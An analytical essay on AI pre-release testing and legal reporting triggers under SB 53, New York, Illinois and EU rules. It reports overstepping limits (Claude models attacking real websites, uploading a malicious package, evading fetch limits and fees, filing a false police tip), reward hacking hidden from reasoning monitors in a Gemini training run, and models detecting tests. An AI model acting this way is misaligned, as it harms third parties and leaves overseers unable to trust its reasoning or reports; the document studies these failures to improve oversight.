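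Reuse can also form a chain. Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5, Opus 5.5 partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1, and Sonnet 5.5 by comparison with Opus 5.5. Even if each step is small and each judgement correct, new models can move further and further from the last one that was thoroughly assessed. Mowshowitz, who agreed with the decision on biological risk for Mythos 5.2, doubted that such incremental comparisons would catch a step change in advance. The best protection is a full assessment at fixed intervals that does not start from the previous model's rating. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the EU's six-monthly updates could serve that purpose if the companies use them to re-examine old conclusions instead of just carrying them forward.

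## What tests catch and what they miss

Testing a model at several stages is worthwhile only if it finds problems that one careful round before release would miss. A direct comparison would need two similar models, one tested once and the other at every stage, and no developer seems to have published one. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which developers chose to disclose, and some measurements of how tests go wrong.

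Repeated testing helps less when the rounds miss a problem for the same reason. Suppose one round misses a certain problem 40% of the time. If three rounds fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising the test, the figure stays at 40% no matter how many rounds the developer runs. Real tests fall somewhere between these two cases.

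### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Tests can miss things a model is able to do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or bad instructions. Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. Developers read these notes for signs of bad behaviour, so they want to know if a model can easily change them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that nobody knew about this ability when the model came out, because there was no benchmark for it. In October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on that benchmark than all the newer models. Developers can discover such abilities only by retesting old models when new tests appear.

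Haste also causes errors, though developers rarely measure them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each test run, for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, acknowledges that this search missed a set of transcripts, including one with a serious incident. Anthropic followed it with a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The larger search found nothing else as serious as the four incidents that Anthropic knew about by then, three of which the quick search had found.

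Test results can also mislead because people may not use the version that the developer tested. Further training can change a model's behaviour markedly, as an expert quoted by Fortune warned in 2025 about fine-tuned versions of Google's models. The safeguards can also differ. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a September 2026 report in The Next Web, says that the filters Anthropic relied on to block help with biological weapons were not running in those chats. Testing the filters with more attacks would not have revealed this, because finding it required a check of the live system.

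Some models can now also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The 2026 report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, covers this problem prominently. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the experts' conclusion that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct".

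Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model released in October 2025. One set of tests put the model in extreme situations to see whether it would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it did not publish the full results because the model had often written that it seemed to be in a test. The company suspected that the model had also recognised the other scenarios as tests without writing so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. The decision was sensible, but Anthropic still had no usable answer to whether the model would do these things, and running the same scenarios again at a later stage would not have produced one.

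Real use also covers many more situations than any test. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming, in which a model could score well by taking an unintended shortcut. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most settings, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. A developer that looked for shortcuts only in programming tasks would have missed many of them. The researchers also found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, substantially increased the rate. A test run before this training would therefore underestimate how often the finished model takes shortcuts.

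Even a well-chosen test can miss rare behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. With 2,000 attempts, about the number of scenarios in the audit of Claude Opus 5.5, the chance is 18%. Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 attempts. At the same rate, ten million responses to customers would contain about a thousand cases. This calculation is too pessimistic for a good audit, because testers deliberately choose situations likely to trigger the behaviour, though they can only choose situations they have thought of.

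### The Gemini 4 Argon training case

In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of its safety work on the model. The paper describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which developers also call reward hacking, means getting a good grade without really doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the known checks and fails on everything else.

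The accident matters because a model can avoid such a penalty by either not taking shortcuts or not mentioning them. If the penalty falls on what the model writes in its reasoning, training rewards both.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

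Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as suspicious features, there were 126 by the end for every original 100, and about 46 of those were silent. That would mean silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while a developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

For comparison, Google also did a similar run where the reasoning was not visible, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though two small runs cannot establish how strong the effect would be in a full-sized model.

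The problem arose during training, and Google found it by reviewing data from the run. A test of the finished model could have caught part of it. Testers who checked the solutions would have seen many shortcuts, but testers who relied on the reasoning would have missed over a third of them. Neither group would have learned that the model had become quieter without comparing it with an earlier snapshot, and both would have had trouble finding the cause. The case is therefore fairly good evidence for testing during training, when a developer can still correct the penalty and restart the run.

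Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They report that Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's October account of unintended actions resulted from a search for more serious incidents. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it attacked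 what it found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

This is the reverse of a model recognising a test. The false belief of being in a simulation does not fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that the models never tried to hide what they had done and in some cases tried to stop the task.

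The incident that the quick search missed is the most useful one for judging when to test. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February but found the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. The test before release had therefore produced clear evidence of a problem, which went unread for about seven months. Anthropic could have caught the problem without another round of tests by having a person or software read the results it already had.

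The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a related problem when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds for general release were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access as standard. In this case, the first round of tests by a second organisation was enough to reveal the problem.

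### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, sorts less serious cases into four categories. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a university's server. In another, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In a third, it got around token or fee requirements for data, in one case by querying a state agency's database without paying. In the fourth, it used URL shorteners to evade limits on its page-fetching tool.

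Anthropic describes most of this as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

Anthropic found most of the cases in the transcript review that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains how the review widened. Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It then added tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those that deliberately allow access so that Anthropic can grade Claude on real-world tasks. It first looked only for incidents as severe as the break-ins, found none, and then searched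 for milder ones. In October it was still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and training exercises with internet access.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long detection could take. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, where Claude filled in the form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam filter, rather than Anthropic's tests or monitoring, prevented any harm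 to the investigation.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this kind of behaviour. According to Rijo, the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to find. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier, in place by the end of August, that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, the time between an action and its discovery could fall from months to seconds, at least for the behaviour the classifier covers.

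The tip came from a model that the public had been using for nine months, and Anthropic found the tip in a later search of its records. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safety when it works autonomously and its tendency to take shortcuts, so the company had looked at closely related behaviour. A test before release with a realistic copy of a police website might well have led to the same false tip, but the number of attempts needed depends on how often the model does such things. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with a problem, as Rijo notes, so nobody outside the company can work out how often that is.

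The new restriction also has a drawback. Testing on a copy of a website is safe, but a capable model may notice the copy. A real website is convincing because real people read what is submitted through its forms. By cutting off live access, Anthropic has made its tests safer but probably somewhat less informative about what Claude does on the open web. If so, monitoring of actual use has to supply the missing information.

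### Problems that tests before release did catch

Tests before release have also changed how developers release their models, most clearly when the tests concern dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution. Machine Herald (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that several developers added safeguards to models that year after tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. The tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but they gave developers enough evidence to act before the public had access.

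In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its vulnerability-finding model, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model's behaviour as an agent had improved. Its total failure rate on one test of reckless actions was 0.8%, against 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. But in a harder version of another test, in which the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, against 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic urged the organisations in the programme not to run the model without monitoring. The company needed both results to give that advice, because a single score would have made the model look either nearly harmless or fairly reckless.

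The wider margin on Opus 5.5's cyber filters is a more recent example. Anthropic has also started running automated monitors over transcripts from its internal tests of unreleased models. It reports that by the end of August these had found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, but that none of these cases had led to a break-in to an outside system. A similar mistake in January went unnoticed until long after the release.

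Delays are harder to document than new safeguards or restricted access. A developer doesn't have to announce that it postponed a release because of a bad test result, and an announced delay may also have commercial reasons. Published cases therefore probably understate what pre-release tests achieve. They also understate the failures, because a company that doesn't search its transcripts will find fewer embarrassing incidents than one that searches 481 million of them.

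### One round or several

Tests before release have worked best for dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to help with a biology problem changes little when it detects that it is being tested, provided it gives its best answers. Specialists can work with it for hours, and their findings usually stay valid for that version. For this kind of risk, one thorough round of tests on the finished model gives a developer most of the information it needs, and earlier tests mainly give it more time to prepare safeguards.

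The case for testing at other stages is much stronger for tendencies and safeguards. Google could see the effect of its misplaced penalty by comparing the beginning of a training run with the end. The unfiltered contractor chats were a failure of the live system. The false tip came from a task that nobody seems to have tried on Haiku 4.5 before its release. One long round of tests just before release would have been a poor substitute for testing at these stages.

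But the cases do not support running the same tests five times. A model that recognises a test scenario before release will probably recognise it afterwards too, and Anthropic's January incident was missed because transcripts went unread, not because there were too few tests. For the same money, comparing snapshots during training, testing capabilities thoroughly before release and monitoring real use afterwards would probably catch more, because each can find problems the others miss.

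Adding tests also carries risk. The break-ins, the false tip and the institute's nine bad runs all happened while people were testing or trying out a model. Developers should expect more such incidents if they test more often with realistic tools and the same imperfect barriers between the test and the outside world. A requirement to test at every stage is therefore safer if it also requires developers to isolate the test environment and read the transcripts promptly.

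## Which releases count as significant

However thoroughly a developer tests a model, outsiders see most of the results only when a release triggers a report. The main texts use four different triggers:

| Text | Words that trigger a report | What counts as a release | What stays undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | New significant public releases of models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Public release | "Significant", and how to compare the power of two models |
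| Hiroshima code (2023) | "New significant releases" of advanced AI systems | No definition | "Significant" and "advanced" |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | "A new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of one | Giving a third party access, with exceptions for development and evaluation | "Substantially modified" |
| EU AI Act | "Placing on the market" | First supply in the EU for distribution or use, paid or free, as part of a commercial activity | Little, but the Commission's interpretation is not binding |

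The White House commitments contain no method for comparing models with different strengths. A new model might trail the leading model in most subjects and still be the best at breaking into computers. The Hiroshima code does not call for any comparison, so a company that follows it decides for itself which releases are significant.

The state laws use a number to identify new frontier models and leave changes to existing ones to judgement. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central provision of SB 53, requires a report before or at deployment. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The company therefore writes its own test, but outsiders can compare its releases with the published wording. Smaller frontier developers must provide a shorter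 report under the same conditions, but they don't have to publish a test.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same trigger but requires large developers to describe their test "in detail". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's duty is in force. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, so during 2027 an Illinois report may depend on a test that the developer has published only because other states require it.

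### What it means to deploy a model

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so giving access to a single customer counts. The definition excludes access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic owe no report when they give an unreleased model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. Purely internal use doesn't count either, since no third party gets access. New York uses the same definition, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also excludes access mainly for research on the model.

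In the EU, the duties for a model on the market begin with its "first making available" there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of this, such as a download, a programming interface, a chatbot and a phone app. Unlike the state laws, the guidelines also count a model that a company uses only internally as being on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

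The word "first" matters because each model has only one first release. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, puts it as "never a new model". On this reading, a developer could sell several generations of product from one pre-training run under different names, and they would all count as one model. To make up for this, the EU requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing the risks, and the Code of Practice requires updated Model Reports. But those reports go to the AI Office, so a customer may never learn that anything changed.

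The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to consider them.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

Lawmakers like training compute because a company can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, the European Commission approximates it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 440 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4.4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 8 × 10^25 operations. Training it would take roughly 37 days on 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

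EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer then has the stricter duties on testing, risk and security. The Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as equally risky, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. The developer cannot use its safeguards to support that argument, because the Commission classifies the model by its risks before mitigation.

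The states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and a model below it is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that legislators removed a provision from California's bill that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Instead, a state department makes yearly recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

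Compute is also a partly subjective measure, because someone has to decide what to count. Both regimes include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts compute used to generate private training data, so a developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. SB 53 has no provision on this. The EU excludes evaluations and red-teaming, which is sensible because more testing would otherwise bring a developer closer to the threshold.

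The EU's treatment of distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the EU does not count the compute that trained the large one. A small model could be trained with 5 × 10^24 operations to imitate a model trained with 10^26, and stay under the EU's threshold while gaining much of the larger model's ability. The Commission could still designate it, but the states have no such power. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models with at least $5 million in compute costs, according to CSIS, but legislators dropped that category.

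Revenue determines how much a developer in the three states has to report. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers publish mostly basic facts about the model. (SB 53 covers these smaller developers too, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above the revenue threshold.) Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million during negotiations. A higher threshold spares companies that would struggle with the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of whether a company can afford safety work. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train the most dangerous model in the world and have to publish only the shorter report.

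### How many models are above the line

In May 2026, CSIS found three models with public estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only those three models and their developers.

That conclusion depends on the public estimates being complete, and they almost certainly aren't. They come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks notable models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10^26. The three models on the list all date from 2025. None of the leading models of 2026 was included, even though Anthropic had released Mythos to selected organisations in April. Some newer models may have used less compute because methods improve, but estimates are often missing only because the developer has kept the figure private.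 The law applies to the compute a company actually used, even if nobody outside the company can work it out.

Later figures are higher but vague. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an article on the July signing, still put the number of models above 10^26 at "a handful". Epoch AI had projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those projections extrapolate a trend and cover only notable models with a new training run. With less than a month until 2027, the true number is probably well above three, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it is close to 30.

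Some compute estimates are also weak because they are inferred from benchmark scores. In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, but labels the figure low-precision and explains that it was inferred this way. Anyone who uses such a figure to check a compute threshold is indirectly checking a capability threshold.

### One model and three events

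Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to post-train it, then sells access in America and Europe. An outside firm later obtains the weights, fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^25 operations and offers customers its own version. The original developer then loosens a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, a change that requires no training compute.

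| Event | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | State laws | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Report only if the model is stronger than every released one | Report if the developer considers the release significant | Full public report | Model Report to the AI Office, if the developer signed the Code |
| Outside fine-tuning | None, unless the firm made the same promise | Up to the firm, if it follows the code | Probably none | None if the firm knows or can estimate the original compute; otherwise the full duties |
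| Weaker filter | None | Unclear | Only if the developer's own test covers it | Updated confidential report if the old reasoning no longer holds |

The first release uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model in the three states. It exceeds their threshold only because the laws count post-training, and it does so two-thirds of the way through that stage. If the developer had sold an early version after 1 × 10^25 operations of post-training, that version would not have needed a report, but a modest update a month later could have needed one. The total is also close enough to the threshold for estimation error to matter. The EU accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and an error that large would put the true total between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^26. Neither issue affects whether the model is covered in the EU, because its total is eleven times the threshold there.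 The developer would have had to notify the Commission when it planned the training.

Training the outside firm's version took a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so it is still a frontier model under SB 53. But the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and the firm has used only a fifth of that amount. The original developer did not deploy the new version, so nobody has to report on a frontier model that is on the market in California. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, and a lawyer could perhaps argue that the firm "trains" a frontier model whose total compute meets the threshold. That result would be surprising, because the Illinois law was designed to match California's.

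Under the EU's guideline, an outside modifier becomes responsible for the new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 1.1 × 10^26 is about 3.7 × 10^25, so the firm is well below the threshold. It would still be below if only pre-training counted, which would put the threshold at 2.7 × 10^25. But if the firm cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The firm has used six times that amount, so it would count as the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission, even though the model and the fine-tuning are the same.

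The substitute rule usefully gives a firm that modifies a model a reason to ask for the original model's training compute, but it also makes the firm's duties depend on whether the original developer discloses that figure. Developers could remove this problem by publishing it.

The European Commission's stated reason for the one-third rule is that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above that threshold will change the risk. This implies that a developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its assessment. That is reasonable for ordinary customisation, but much less so when, for example, another firm uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train the model to write attack software, which is more compute than it took to train some models the EU presumes to be risky.

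The loosened filter may increase the danger to the public more than the fine-tuning does, because every customer gets the change at once. The filter may be a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can argue in good faith that it has not modified the model. In California, the outcome depends on what the developer's framework says. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have to reassess the risk because its earlier justification assumed a stronger filter, but neither regime guarantees that the public will be told.

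### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Mythos

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its app within days. It published the model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. Google had told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

An experimental version may change within weeks and soon make a careful report out of date, which is a fair argument for waiting. But the people using Gemini 2.5 Pro faced whatever risks it had from the first day, and they could have used the warnings. SB 53, which came later, has no exception for experiments. Google could try to argue that a public trial is mainly a way to evaluate the model, but that would be difficult with a free app that people use for homework and work emails. Google might not need that argument, because Gemini 2.5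 Pro was not among the three models with public estimates above 10^26.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". This was a decent defence under the White House wording, since stronger models were already available. The defence is weaker under the Hiroshima wording, because GPT-4.1 was a major product and clearly better at programming than GPT-4o, which many customers were using.

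The case also suggests that compute thresholds can miss significant releases. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, saying that GPT-4.1 was similar or better at many important tasks and much cheaper to run. GPT-4.5 is one of three models publicly estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. GPT-4.1's price suggests, but does not prove, that it was below that threshold. If it was, a model not covered by current state laws replaced one that was covered. Someone who read only the reports on the largest models would have missed GPT-4.1, the model businesses were moving to.

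Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raises the question of whether giving a model to a few organisations counts as a release. Anthropic published a system card, although a promise limited to "public" releases would not have required one. SB 53 would require a report for a model above its threshold shared in this way, because the organisations were third parties and received Mythos to use on their own software rather than mainly to evaluate it.

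California's broader rule seems right here. Restricting access lowers the risk of misuse, but a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities can still affect people outside the chosen group. A full public report might tell attackers what to look for, but SB 53 allows a developer to redact details to protect public safety or cybersecurity, if it explains the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

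If none of the selected organisations received Mythos in the EU, the duties attached to placing it on the EU market would not have begun, even if the model could find flaws in software that European hospitals use. Government restrictions can also keep a model off the EU market. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens.

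### Small updates, open weights and new tools

The three disputes each concerned a single release, but a reporting trigger can also fail when a developer makes a series of small releases. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis noted that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Under the state laws, a newly trained model above 10^26 operations needs a report however little it differs from the last one. But a developer that updates an existing model must report only substantial modifications, and it may compare each update with the one just before it.

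Suppose a company treats a 10% improvement on some measure as substantial and makes five updates of 8% each. No single update reaches the 10% threshold, yet the final version is 47% better than the original (1.08^5 = 1.47). A good framework would therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full report, which SB 53 does not require.

With open weights, the duty applies too early, when the developer publishes the model, and usually doesn't apply again when others modify it. Publishing the weights is clearly deployment, since it lets others copy and modify the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open models with systemic risk are not exempt from the EU duties. But anyone can then remove the model's refusal training with far less than a third of its original compute. Doing so makes that person neither a frontier developer in California nor, in most cases,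 a provider in the EU. The original developer's first report therefore has to cover what happens when others remove the safeguards, because a report on only the published version leaves out most of the risk.

New tools cause a similar problem even when the model receives no further training. A company might connect a year-old model to a web browser, a payment account and a program that lets it work unattended for days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. This spares thousands of small businesses a duty they could not sensibly carry out, but it also means that the company that knows most about the new agent does not have to report on it under these laws. The model's developer does have reporting duties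 but may not know that the agent exists.

The rules are only a little clearer when the model's own developer adds the tools. The compute has not changed, and whether the model counts as substantially modified again depends on the company's framework. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a post-training modification more broadly, as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means". That wording would cover tools, but it might also cover a new instruction in a chatbot's settings, so a law that used it would need to set a minimum size of change.

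### Other ways to draw the line

By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover "substantially modified", the vaguest of the important terms. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that let a company know early whether the law covers it, and that outsiders can verify.

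A capability trigger would require a report when a model can do something newly dangerous, or is clearly better than the last model the company reported on. Its great advantage is that it would cover efficient or distilled models that fall below the compute threshold. Newsom cited the danger of smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047, and the EU's power to designate models partly addresses it. The main objection is that a developer that tests carelessly could miss the changes that should trigger a report. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, has this weakness because it lifts some duties if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" from a model it has already evaluated.

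Capability can be easier for outsiders to verify than compute. Anyone with access can run a public benchmark on a released model, while Epoch AI often has to guess its compute. Dangerous abilities are harder for outsiders to measure because safeguards block the relevant questions. A capability trigger would also miss a release with a weaker filter or a new tendency to deceive. It would work best as a backstop to the compute threshold. A legislature could also let an official decide which releases count. The federal executive order of June 2026 sets no compute figure and leaves the choice of covered models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. That is flexible, but a developer can't know in advance whether the order will cover its model, and outsiders can't check the reasoning.

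Reports at fixed intervals would remove the need to decide which releases are significant. They could also cover loosened filters, new tools, internal models and the accumulation of small updates, all of which are hard to cover with a duty tied to releases. But if a company reported every 90 days and released models at random times, its customers would wait an average of 45 days for a report on a new model, and all four of Google's autumn models could have come out between two reports. People need information about a model when they decide whether to use it, so periodic reports should supplement release reports rather than replace them.

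Legislators could also attach the duty to the company instead of the model. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, does this in part. According to CSIS, it covers a developer that has spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on its models in the past 12 months. If every release by such a company needed a report, OpenAI could not have avoided one by classifying GPT-4.1 as a non-frontier model. Dangers such as theft and unsafe internal use also concern the company as a whole. But customers would learn little from a company-wide document about the particular model they are using, and a duty to report on every release would include harmless products such as a transcription tool. Spending is also difficult for outsiders to check. California has not fully settled which companies to cover, and Ziosi lists this among the decisions officials face as they implement SB 53.

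The easiest change would be a one-page report for minor updates. The developer could state what it had changed, which tests it had repeated, and which earlier results it still relied on. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 would then have had this information on the first day, and no company could plausibly complain about the work involved. SB 53 already includes a short report, but it applies this lighter requirement to small companies rather than minor releases.

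With short reports, a company could file a page for a change that deserved a full assessment, and readers could miss the important notices among dozens of trivial ones. A notice about a weaker filter might also help attackers, although the developer could leave out the details. A workable rule would therefore require a full report when the model has changed substantially since the last full report, counting changes to tools and safeguards as well as training, or when six months have passed. Compute would then determine only which companies have to report, and it is better suited to that than to determining which of their releases matter.

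## What a transparency report has to contain

The required contents of a report depend on where the developer sells the model and on the developer's revenue. A small frontier developer in California can comply with a few lines on a web page. A signatory of the EU Code of Practice must send the AI Office a detailed file that includes random samples of the model's test answers, but the public may never see that file.

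### Two lists in the state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) has one list of required disclosures for every frontier developer and a second for large ones. Under the first, a developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A start-up would probably meet the requirements by giving its web address, an email address for questions and a few facts about its model. It could write that the model came out on 3 March, works in English and Spanish, produces text and suits office work, and that customers may not use it to build weapons. None of the required items covers the model's dangers, so if the start-up's own tests had shown that the model could help someone produce a pathogen, the start-up could leave this out of its report.

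A large frontier developer must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under the framework for this model

The legal definition of catastrophic risk limits what the summaries have to cover. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice contributed to 500 separate deaths over a year would fall outside the definition.

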